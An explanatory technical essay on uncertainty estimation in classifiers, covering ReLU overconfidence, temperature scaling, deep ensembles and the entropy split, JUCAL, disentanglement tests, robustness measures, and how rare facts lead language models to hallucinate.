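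A ReLU network replaces every negative internal value with zero. As long as the same values stay positive, each class's score is a linear function of the input. There are only finitely many patterns of positive and negative values, so as the input moves further out in a fixed direction, the pattern eventually stops changing. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and softmax gives the highest-scoring class a probability close to 1.

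Suppose a network classifies birds using only body length, and its score for species A exceeds its score for species B by 1 for every centimetre above 20. It gives a 21 cm bird a 73% probability of being species A, and a 25 cm bird a 99.3% probability. If no bird in the training sample was longer than 25 cm, the network should be least confident about a 40 cm bird, but it gives that bird a probability of practically 100%.

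However, Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. A uniform prior gives the same answer for the white bird.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained networks on four sets of pictures and recorded their average confidence on unfamiliar ones. They compared ordinary training with a method in which half of the training pictures were random noise and the network had to learn to give every class the same probability on them. The method also altered the noise during training to find versions on which the network was still confident. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

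| Pictures shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

With ordinary training, the network was right about 91% of the time on its own test pictures, so it was only slightly overconfident there. House numbers, like the apple in NIST's example, belonged to none of the classes it had learned, which were all animals and vehicles, so none of its answers about them could be right.

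Training with noise greatly lowered confidence on noise and on pictures of house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It made no difference for pictures from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training pictures. This suggests that a network can learn low confidence for the kinds of unfamiliar input included in its training, but may not extend it to other kinds.

### Why one temperature is not enough

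Temperature scaling does not fix the network's overconfidence about the 40 cm bird. Setting T = 2 reduces the gap between the scores from 20 to 10, but the confidence is still above 99.99%. With any fixed T, the network still becomes almost certain, only further out.

The same weakness affects more ordinary cases. Suppose a network assigns 98% confidence to its answer for every picture. Nine tenths of the pictures show birds that are common in the training sample, and the network classifies 98% of these correctly. The rest show rare birds, and it classifies 75% of these correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, so the best temperature is about 1.25, which lowers every confidence to 95.7%. The classifier is now calibrated on average, but it is slightly underconfident about the common birds and overconfident by 21 percentage points about the rare ones.

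To lower confidence on the rare birds to 75%, T must be about 3.5. That would lower confidence on the common birds to 75% too, because the correction depends only on the scores, which are the same for both groups. This is the grouping loss from the bird example, which recalibration can't remove. Even if the scores differ somewhat, with two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. Lowering confidence only where examples are scarce requires information besides the scores that indicates scarcity.

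### Training several networks

An ensemble provides one. The recipe has four steps:

1. Train several networks of the same design on the same task, each with different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order.
2. Run the new picture through all of them.
3. Average their probabilities. The average is the ensemble's stated probability.
4. Measure how much the networks disagree.

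The networks in an ensemble usually give similar probabilities for a picture when the training sample contains many like it, because they all have to fit the same evidence. When the sample contains few or none, the training loss hardly constrains their outputs, which depend on the random starting weights and can differ widely.

Researchers had long combined neural networks to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) studied whether combining them also gives good estimates of uncertainty, and believed they were the first to do so. They recommended using five networks and optionally adding slightly altered copies of the training examples. Bayesian neural networks, then the main alternative, learn a probability distribution over the weights but are slower to train and harder to build. Lakshminarayanan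 and colleagues report that their ensembles were calibrated at least as well as approximate Bayesian networks and were less certain about examples from unknown classes.

They trained every network on the whole training sample. The older practice, bootstrapping, draws a new sample of the same size from the original with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Each network then trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments this made the results worse.

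### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a set of probabilities in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

For two classes, entropy is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 at 100%. The entropy of an ensemble's average probabilities splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement.

The disagreement, also called mutual information, is how much uncertainty about the class would fall, on average, if we knew which network to believe. The table gives examples with two networks.

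| Probability of species A from each network | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two pairs both average to 50%, which hides the difference between them. In the first pair, each network gives a fairly high probability to a different species. The same training sample has led to opposite answers, which suggests that it contains too few pictures like this one. In the second pair, both networks give the two species about equal probability, which suggests a missing feature, as with the brown birds. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses, and the second to several doctors who all say they can't tell.

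An image classifier can't count matching pictures, but this lets it choose between the replies suggested earlier for the yellow and brown birds.

The bird example shows how the formula works in an ideal case. The ensemble is very large, each member uses one value for q, the true frequency of species A, and these values follow the posterior distribution for that colour.

| Bird | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
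|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Brown, colour only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |
| White | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The white bird has by far the most disagreement and the brown bird has almost none, which is the right order. But more examples can sometimes reduce the average entropy too. If all yellow birds belong to species A, enough examples would bring the yellow bird's 0.55 bits down to almost zero.

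The white bird's 0.28 bits is also below the 0.53 bits for the networks that output 0.9 and 0.1, although nobody has ever seen a white bird of either species. Some researchers object that a measure of ignorance should be highest for complete ignorance. Heiss and colleagues reply that the exact ranking rarely matters in practice. Far from the training data, ReLU networks tend to output probabilities near 0 or 1 because their scores keep growing, so strong disagreement among them means that the input is unfamiliar. Heiss and colleagues would treat any value above the white bird's as high.

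Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive how fast the disagreement should shrink. For two classes and a large sample, it is approximately

variance of the estimated probability / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability and the result is in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. A classifier that estimates p by counting n examples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the disagreement is 1/(2n), or about 0.72/n bits. That gives 0.0007 bits for 1,000 brown birds, in line with the table, and doubling the number of examples halves it. The derivation assumes that the true pattern is one the network can represent.

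### What networks trained on the same examples miss

When every network trains on the same sample, their disagreement doesn't directly measure how much chance affected which examples were sampled. If the sample contains four yellow birds, all of species A, every network will tend to classify yellow birds as species A. Another sample of four might have included a yellow bird of species B, but none of the networks has seen one.

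Jain and Bates measured how much the training sample contributes to disagreement among networks. They made new versions of the sample by giving each example a random weight, which avoids leaving any out, and trained a separate ensemble on each version. This let them separate the disagreement due to the examples from the disagreement due to each network's random starting weights and order of training. In their experiments, the random starts and order accounted for most of the disagreement, and ordinary ensembles captured this part. Jain and Bates think this is why ensembles work well despite using a single sample.

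The result is reassuring for large networks, whose training involves a lot of randomness. It doesn't apply to a simple classifier with no randomness in training, because five such classifiers that count the same four yellow birds all give the same answer.

Some researchers have instead tried to build a single network that can represent ignorance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents one that assigns belief to sets of classes, such as "A or B", as well as to single classes. Its uncertainty about a handwritten 3 was low when the digit was rotated by up to about 30 degrees in either direction, and high beyond that.

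### Correcting the two parts separately

Even when an ensemble's networks disagree about the right pictures, they can disagree too much or too little. The amount depends on the weight decay (the penalty on large weights), the learning rate, whether each network gets its own bootstrap sample, and many other choices that engineers usually make for accuracy. If the weight decay is too strong, for example, each network tends to be underconfident while the networks agree too much. Raising the temperature then makes the ensemble even less confident about familiar pictures, and lowering it makes the ensemble more overconfident about unfamiliar ones.

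Heiss and colleagues propose a correction with two constants, which they call joint uncertainty calibration, or JUCAL. It works on networks that have already been through training and needs only their outputs:

1. Divide each network's scores by a constant, c₁, as in temperature scaling.
2. Calculate the average score for each class across the networks, and multiply each network's distance from that average by a second constant, c₂.
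3. Convert each network's new scores into probabilities with softmax, and average the probabilities.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of c₁ and c₂, and keep the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-back labelled examples.

If f_m stands for the scores of network m, f̄ for the average scores and M for the number of networks, the corrected probabilities are

(1/M) Σ softmax(((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m) / c₁).

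When both constants are 1, the ensemble is unchanged. Raising c₁ above 1 makes each network's predictions less confident, and raising c₂ above 1 makes the networks' predictions differ more from one another.

Suppose two networks each classify a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one. They score species A above species B by 3.0 and 3.2 on the familiar picture, and by 4 and 2 on the unfamiliar one. The table shows the ensemble's confidence with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, and with a single temperature chosen to have the same effect on the unfamiliar picture.

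| Picture | Uncorrected | JUCAL | One temperature (T = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Unfamiliar | 93% | 75% | 75% |

JUCAL moves the gaps for the unfamiliar picture from 4 and 2 to 6 and 0, so one network becomes almost certain and the other undecided. For the familiar picture, the gaps only move to 3.4 and 2.8. The temperature lowers the confidence for both pictures. If both networks are at exactly 50% on a picture, it stays at 50% under either method.

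The two constants partly depend on each other. For example, when the average is 50%, the total entropy is at its maximum, so more disagreement must come with lower average entropy.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method mainly on text. They used the stored outputs of language models with between 17 million and 770 million parameters. Other researchers had trained these models on six classification tasks, each with a full data set and a version containing 10% of the data, for twelve data sets in total. Heiss and colleagues built ensembles of 5 and 50 members by repeatedly adding the model that most improved the result on held-back examples. Training the original models took 3,800 hours on graphics processors, while fitting the two constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

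Ensembles of 50 models had a lower logarithmic loss with JUCAL than when uncorrected or temperature-scaled on all twelve data sets, and most of the differences were statistically significant. JUCAL reduced the loss by up to 15%, and the lists of classes needed to include the right one 99% of the time were up to 20% shorter. On most of the data sets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

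Part of the benefit comes from applying a temperature to each model before averaging, not from the second constant. Compared with applying the temperature to the average, this shortened the lists and improved the ensemble's ranking of its answers by certainty. Applying it to the average had no effect on the ranking.

When trained on the full data sets, which had ten times as many examples as the reduced ones, the models in each corrected 50-model ensemble disagreed less on all six tasks, but their average entropy did not consistently fall. This is what should happen if disagreement reflects too few examples and average entropy reflects missing features, although six tasks are a small test.

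Heiss and colleagues also applied JUCAL to ensembles of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of handwritten digits and clothing. They report that across all their experiments, it was almost never significantly worse than the alternatives on any measure. They describe the paper as preliminary, and their held-back sets were rather large. With a small held-back set, the choice of c₂ could depend on a few unfamiliar cases.

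JUCAL also can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. If they have all learned that longer birds belong to species A, their scores for a 40 cm bird might favour A by 20 and 22. Setting c₂ = 3 changes these gaps to 18 and 24, so the ensemble still gives A a probability of practically 100%.

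## Tests of whether a model can tell which cause is at work

In an ensemble, disagreement among the networks should indicate too few examples, and high average entropy in their predictions should indicate a missing feature. Researchers can't check this on ordinary pictures, because they don't know how much each cause contributes to the uncertainty about a given picture. They therefore create one of the causes deliberately and see which measure changes.

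Testing whether a model can tell which cause is at work takes two experiments. In one, researchers train on smaller and smaller parts of the sample, which should raise disagreement without changing average entropy. In the other, they keep the full sample but randomly label a growing share of the examples, which should raise average entropy without changing disagreement. Removing a feature would be closer to the problem of the brown birds, but none of the experiments below did that. It would also make the result harder to interpret, because a rule with fewer features needs fewer examples, so disagreement should fall as well.

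Early results were discouraging. Valdenegro-Toro (2022) found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty influenced each other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, and none produced two measures that each responded to a single cause. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.78 on ImageNet and at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10.

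De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that such a correlation doesn't prove the measures have failed. If the rare birds in a collection also tend to be the blurry ones, even two perfect measures would be correlated. Showing that each measure responds to its own cause isn't enough either, because total uncertainty responds to both causes. A method has to pass all four parts of the two experiments.

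### Removing examples and randomising labels

De Jong and colleagues first posted their tests in August 2024 and revised them in February 2026. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the examples, and then randomised between 0% and 100% of the labels. They used small pictures of clothing, the CIFAR-10 images, a table of wines, and recordings of brain activity. They obtained several predictions for each case, either from an ensemble of ten networks or from one of three methods that randomly alter a single network.

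Each experiment gives a correlation between each measure and the error rate. Of these four correlations, two should be 1 and two should be 0. The score is the average distance from these targets, so lower is better. A system that reported total uncertainty for both measures would score about 0.5, because two correlations would be close to their targets and two would be off by about 1.

With the entropy split from the previous section, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.46 on average, where lower is better. Another split, in which each network also estimates how noisy its own scores are, scored between 0.51 and 0.73, which is no better than reporting the same number twice. Flipout, which alters a single network, had the lowest average, while the ensembles averaged 0.43. These rankings are not very stable, because Flipout had produced no epistemic uncertainty at all in Valdenegro-Toro's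 earlier tests.

The table gives the results for ensembles that used the entropy split. For ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues report the size of the last two correlations but not their sign.

| Correlation with the error rate | Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pretrained networks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, removing examples | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Average entropy, randomising labels | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
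| Disagreement, randomising labels | 0 | 0.31 | at least 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy, removing examples | 0 | −0.90 | at least 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Disagreement did very well on ImageNet, where it rose when examples were scarce and barely changed with the random labels. Average entropy failed in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest when the networks had the fewest examples, probably because of the overconfidence described earlier. A user who took low average entropy to mean that the classes were easy to separate would be most wrong with the smallest training sample.

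The three pretrained networks, which all learned CIFAR-10 starting from the same network trained on ImageNet, did worse than a system that reports the same number for both measures. They disagreed very little, and both measures followed the error rate in both experiments. Developers often start from a pretrained network because they then need fewer training examples, so the good ImageNet result may not apply to the classifiers they use.

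A correlation also doesn't show how much a measure changes. If disagreement rose from 0.100 to 0.101 bits as the labels became random, the correlation could be 1 even though the change was harmless. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore divides the percentage rise in the epistemic measure by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, and treats a ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination. Both kinds of test average over a whole data set, and de Jong and colleagues warn that a good average doesn't guarantee the right explanation for a single picture.

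### Why average entropy changes with the sample size

Even the ideal ensemble from the bird example, whose members follow the posterior distribution exactly, fails the first experiment, so badly behaved networks are only part of the problem. The table gives the ensemble's results, in bits, as examples of two colours arrive, one evenly mixed between the species and the other found only in species A.

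| Examples | Mixed colour: average entropy | Mixed colour: disagreement | Pure colour: average entropy | Pure colour: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no examples, both colours start at 0.72, like the white bird, and that figure is wrong for both. The disagreement of 0.28 bits is also wrong as a prediction of how much uncertainty more examples would remove. Unlimited examples remove one bit for the pure colour and none for the mixed one.

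Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, that disagreement only estimates the uncertainty that would go away, and that both estimates can be very inaccurate when examples are few. They simulated simple models with between 1 and 1,000 examples, and the estimates were poor for small samples even though the models could represent the true pattern exactly. They think this helps explain why the two measures seem entangled in tests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measures to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because cases with few examples are the ones the separation is supposed to identify.

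### Two words for more than two quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues also blame the vocabulary. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty left after unlimited training, the spread of labels in the training data, the spread of labels in the test data, and the average entropy of the current model. These quantities can differ greatly. For example, if volunteers mislabel a tenth of the birds in the training set and an ornithologist labels those in the test set, only the training labels are noisy. Researchers also use "epistemic" for several things, including uncertainty about the network's weights, disagreement between predictions, and the improvement that unlimited data would bring. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an article on the ICLR Blogposts site, also finds that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

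As a replacement, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision that somebody has to make:

1. State the possible actions and what each would cost if it turned out to be wrong.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected cost under the classifier's current probabilities. That cost is the uncertainty.
3. State how new examples would be collected and how the classifier would learn from them.
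4. Work out how much the cost in step 2 would fall on average. That fall is the reducible part.

Familiar measures of uncertainty follow from the choice of penalty. The uncertainty in step 2 is the variance with a squared penalty and the entropy with the logarithmic penalty.

In the white bird example, with a loss of 10 for a wrong name, a user who has to guess expects to lose 5. After unlimited white birds, the classifier would know the true frequency q, and the user's expected loss would be 10 times the smaller of q and 1 − q. That averages 2.5 if all values of q are equally plausible, so half of the uncertainty is reducible. A second user, with the same bird and classifier, can also ask an ornithologist for a loss of 1. This user would ask now and lose 1. After unlimited examples, asking would still be the best choice unless q was below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the average loss would be 0.9.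 Only a tenth of this user's uncertainty is reducible.

The account makes clear what has to be specified, but the numbers are no easier to obtain. They depend on predicting what the new examples will look like, and usually the only tool for that is the classifier whose knowledge is in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and advise estimating the gain from a modest number of further examples instead of an unlimited number, and testing the model on outside data before trusting it.

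They also found that disagreement was a better guide than total entropy to which examples to label next, even where it estimated the long-run gain less accurately. Their explanation is that disagreement comes closer to measuring how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next example. A developer can therefore use disagreement to choose pictures to label even if it does not measure everything the model has yet to learn.

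*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not randomness, yet can't be reduced by any amount of the same kind of data. Suppose a museum's records divide birds into "type 1" and "type 2", but the key that links the types to species A and B is lost. A million more such records would leave the species of every bird in doubt, while one look at the key would settle all of them. This uncertainty isn't aleatoric, because nothing here is random, but it isn't epistemic either if "epistemic" means whatever more training data would remove. The paper concludes that reducibility depends on how new observations are obtained as well as on the uncertainty itself.

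The distinction also has defenders. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) cites Sale and colleagues (2026) as arguing that the distinction is still valid and that its problems come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Probably the best argument for the distinction is practical, that the cause of low confidence affects what to do next. De Jong and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures. In one, the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the classifier, so a person may recognise it, while in the other something blocks the view and the user should take another picture.

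Critics can reply that the user needs to know how much each action would help and could estimate that directly, as in the four steps above, but the estimate would still depend on why the classifier is unsure. It seems reasonable to keep the two causes as questions for a developer to investigate, and to be much more sceptical of any single number that is supposed to separate them.

### When all the networks are wrong

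Disagreement between networks can't reveal a mistake that they all make. In the earlier example, species A consists of the middle-sized birds. Logistic regression on size can raise or lower its score for A only at a constant rate as size increases. If small, medium and large birds are equally common, and medium is exactly halfway between the other two, the small birds pull the best slope up as much as the large birds pull it down. With enough examples, the slope is therefore zero and the model gives every bird a one-in-three chance of belonging to A.

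The birds' size identifies their species perfectly, but an ensemble of such classifiers gets every medium bird wrong. Its members agree completely and their average entropy is high, at 0.92 bits, which is usually taken to mean that the data lack a feature that would separate the species. Correcting the errors requires a less rigid model, not more birds or recordings of their song.

Alamri and colleagues give a formula that shows what is missing. Let p be the probability of species A from one classifier, p̄ the average over the ensemble and q the true frequency. They imagine drawing a species from each classifier's own probabilities and penalising the true frequency as if it were the forecast. This is a form of what decision theorists call subjective risk, an expected loss under the model's own beliefs. With squared error, its average over the ensemble is

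(p̄ − q)² + average of (p − p̄)² + average of p(1 − p).

The second term is disagreement and the third is the noise that the ensemble reports. For a medium bird, the three terms are 0.44, 0 and 0.22. A system can calculate the last two from its own outputs, but it needs the true frequency to calculate the first, which is the largest here.

Alamri and colleagues use the formula to defend the existing measures, which they regard as consequences of the chosen penalty. The logarithmic penalty gives the entropy split, with an extra term for bias. Different measures of disagreement therefore give different results without contradicting one another. For two networks that give 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement makes up 64% of the reported uncertainty under squared error and 53% under entropy, so a message such as "64% of this uncertainty is due to too few examples" would be far too precise.

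Neural networks are flexible enough to learn that species A is the middle-sized one, but *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that they are biased too. Training on a limited sample requires some regularization, such as weight decay, which smooths away real patterns. The paper calls current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", because no method can include this bias without knowing the truth.

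The main illustration from Jiménez and colleagues predicts a number from one feature. The true curve bends sharply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the noise is large. An ensemble of neural networks fitted too smooth a curve on the left. Its noise estimate there included its own errors, and its networks' predictions differed little. They found the same problem in a real data set. All their experiments predict numbers, but the example of the medium birds shows that classifiers can fail in the same way.

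They also tested how much of the remaining uncertainty an ensemble captures. They drew 20 new training samples from the known pattern and trained ten networks on each to measure how much predictions vary when both the sample and the random start change. The predictions of an ordinary ensemble of ten networks varied less, because all ten had learned from one sample. Jain and Bates found that random starts account for most of the disagreement, but they reweighted the examples in a single sample instead of drawing new ones, so their finding doesn't rule this out. Jiménez and colleagues found that ensembles trained on resampled versions of the data also missed some of this variation.

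An incomplete measure can still be useful. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert judgement, and using several methods together.

### How far the probabilities could be wrong

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how wrong the learned probabilities could be before the predicted class changes, rather than how much the classifier has yet to learn. Their method needs a classifier that learns joint probabilities, such as the chance that a bird is both yellow and of species A. They mix these with an arbitrary second set of probabilities in the proportions 1 − ε and ε. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of the second set changes the predicted class.

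The most damaging choice puts all its weight on the rival class with the same features. If d is the difference between the joint probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up, the prediction stops being robust when (1 − ε)d = ε, which gives

ε = d / (1 + d).

Suppose a classifier has learned the following probabilities for yellow and grey birds.

| Bird | Joint probability with A | Joint probability with B | Confidence in A | Robustness |
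|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.005 | 0.001 | 83% | 0.4% |
| Grey | 0.500 | 0.100 | 83% | 29% |

The confidence is the same for both birds. But the prediction for yellow birds could change if just 0.4% of the learned distribution should have been yellow birds of species B, while 29% of the distribution would have to be wrong to change the prediction for grey birds.

In this example, robustness separates a rare colour from a common one, but it doesn't always reveal the cause of low confidence. The white bird and the brown bird both have a robustness of zero because the two species are tied for each. The formula also depends on a colour's share of the sample, not on the number of examples of that colour. If a sample of a million birds includes 1,000 red ones, all of species A, the robustness for a red bird is only about 0.1%, although the evidence is far better than for the yellow bird.

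Detavernier and De Bock tested the method on artificial data with three classes and four features, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They trained it on 25, 50 or 100 examples, with 100 different training samples for each setting. They ranked 1,000 test cases by reliability and measured accuracy on the cases at the top of each ranking. The rankings based on uncertainty, including entropy and disagreement, got worse as the training samples got smaller. The rankings based on robustness worsened less and varied less from one sample to another. Their accuracy dropped considerably only with 25 examples and a training population that differed strongly from the test population. With 100 examples and no such difference, the two approaches performed about equally well.

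The advantage shrank on real data. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), Detavernier and De Bock report 14 comparisons on public data sets about subjects such as credit, solar flares and school results. To score each ranking, they had the classifier reject more and more of the cases ranked least reliable and averaged its accuracy on the rest. On my count of their figures, entropy beat the measure described above in 11 of the 14 comparisons. A second robustness measure, designed for naive Bayes, did better, beating entropy in 6.

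They also took a weighted average of each case's positions in the entropy and robustness rankings, with weights chosen on the training data. With the first robustness measure, the combined ranking scored higher than either ranking alone in 8 of the 14 comparisons, usually by a small margin. On one of the solar flare sets, it scored 0.884, compared with 0.860 for entropy and 0.869 for robustness. Robustness therefore looks useful as an additional check on whether to withhold an answer, especially when the training sample is small, but it can't show whether the cause is too few examples or missing features.

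### Giving the user a reason

A developer can give some reasons for low confidence without splitting the uncertainty by cause. For example, the developer can report the number of matching training examples, or name a feature that the records lack, whatever the ensemble's outputs are.

For photographs, strong disagreement among networks supports a cautious statement such as "Networks trained on the same pictures give different answers here, so more pictures like this one may help." Weak disagreement doesn't show that more pictures wouldn't help, because the networks may share a bias, an unlucky sample or a pretrained starting point, each of which lowers disagreement without making the answer more reliable.

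High average entropy supports a weaker conclusion, because it can come from a missing feature, wrong labels, a model that is too rigid or, as with the white bird, a lack of examples. The system can report that its networks don't separate the classes well with the information they use, but it shouldn't add that the uncertainty is irreducible or that asking a person would be pointless. De Jong and colleagues point out that people who use such systems often have information the model lacks. They conclude that separated uncertainties shouldn't be trusted without thorough testing in the setting where people will use them.

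To name the cause with more confidence, a developer has to test it by adding examples, trying a more flexible model, and recording another feature for some of the cases. These tests give results for groups of cases, so the message should refer to the group: "For brown birds, doubling the number of pictures did not improve accuracy, but recording the song did."

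## Language models and rarely mentioned facts

In a stage called pretraining, a language model learns probabilities for pieces of text from a very large collection of documents. It writes by drawing from those probabilities. The documents mention some facts thousands of times, others once and many not at all, so the model often has too few examples to answer a question correctly, but it may answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

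Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors and persist because the most influential tests reward guessing.

### From writing answers to judging them

Their method turns any language model into a classifier for the question "Is this a valid output?":

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid.
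2. Build a set of test cases. Half are valid texts, with the same frequencies as in the source of the training documents. The other half are errors, all equally likely.
3. Label a text valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise, label it an error.
4. Count how often these labels are wrong. This is the classification error.

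The generation error is the probability that the language model writes an error when it produces text. The two are related by

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the true frequency of those texts.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the classifier labels as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test cases, but the language model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

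If the classifier labels valid texts as errors, the model has given each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less. Suppose these texts make up 30% of what people write. A model with δ = 0 must also give a total probability of 30% to texts at or below this threshold. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the 30% goes to errors.

The inequality holds for any language model, but it assumes that the training documents contain no errors. Real documents do contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to increase the model's errors. The bound is also informative only if possible errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability could lower its average logarithmic loss by rescaling their probabilities.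 Training on a limited sample weakens this argument, as it does for other classifiers. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after later training.

### One unseen birthday

Suppose half the documents that mention a certain person's birthday give the date and the other half say it is unknown, but none of those in the training sample give the date. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364, or 0.27%. The table applies the inequality to three possible models.

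| What the model writes | Classification error | δ | Lower bound on generation error | Actual generation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" half the time, otherwise a random date | 25% | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 25% | 50% | None | 0% |
| "I don't know" half the time, otherwise always the same wrong date | 25.1% | 50% | None | 50% |

The model that picks random dates imitates the documents as well as it can. It has learned that they often give a date, so it writes one, and the date is nearly always wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that including documents that admit ignorance in the training sample doesn't solve the problem.

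A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. The inequality still holds because δ is 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would imitate the documents poorly.

"Miscalibrated" here refers to how often a model produces certain texts, not, as it usually does, to how often its answers are right. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has the right confidence in each, about 0.3%. But it then draws one of those dates and states it as if it were certain, so the reader never sees the low number.

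### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays nearly fit this description, since nothing else in a text reveals the date. There is no irreducible error, because one reliable document gives the answer, but documents about other people don't help.

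The singleton rate gives an estimate of how often a model should be expected to be wrong. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training sample, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the sample contains a million statements of birthdays. Of these, 200,000 are about people who appear only once, and 800,000 are about 40,000 better-known people who appear 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people in the sample appear only once.

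The share of observations that appear only once in a sample estimates how much the sample is missing. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper about the frequencies of species. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%.

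To see why, let μ be the share of one species among all birds. The probability that this species appears exactly once among N birds is Nμ(1 − μ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all species and dividing by N gives the expected singleton rate,

Σ μ(1 − μ)^(N−1).

The expression μ(1 − μ)^(N−1) is also the probability that a species is absent from the first N − 1 birds and then appears as the Nth. The expected singleton rate therefore equals the chance that the Nth bird belongs to a new species.

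For the million birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% means that about one in five new questions will concern somebody the sample never mentioned, provided that questions and documents mention people in the same proportions. If the model guesses these people's birthdays, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. This can happen even if it has memorised the birthdays of all 200,000 people the sample mentioned once.

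The full theorem subtracts some corrections. For birthdays, if s is the singleton rate, then with a probability of at least 99%

generation error ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

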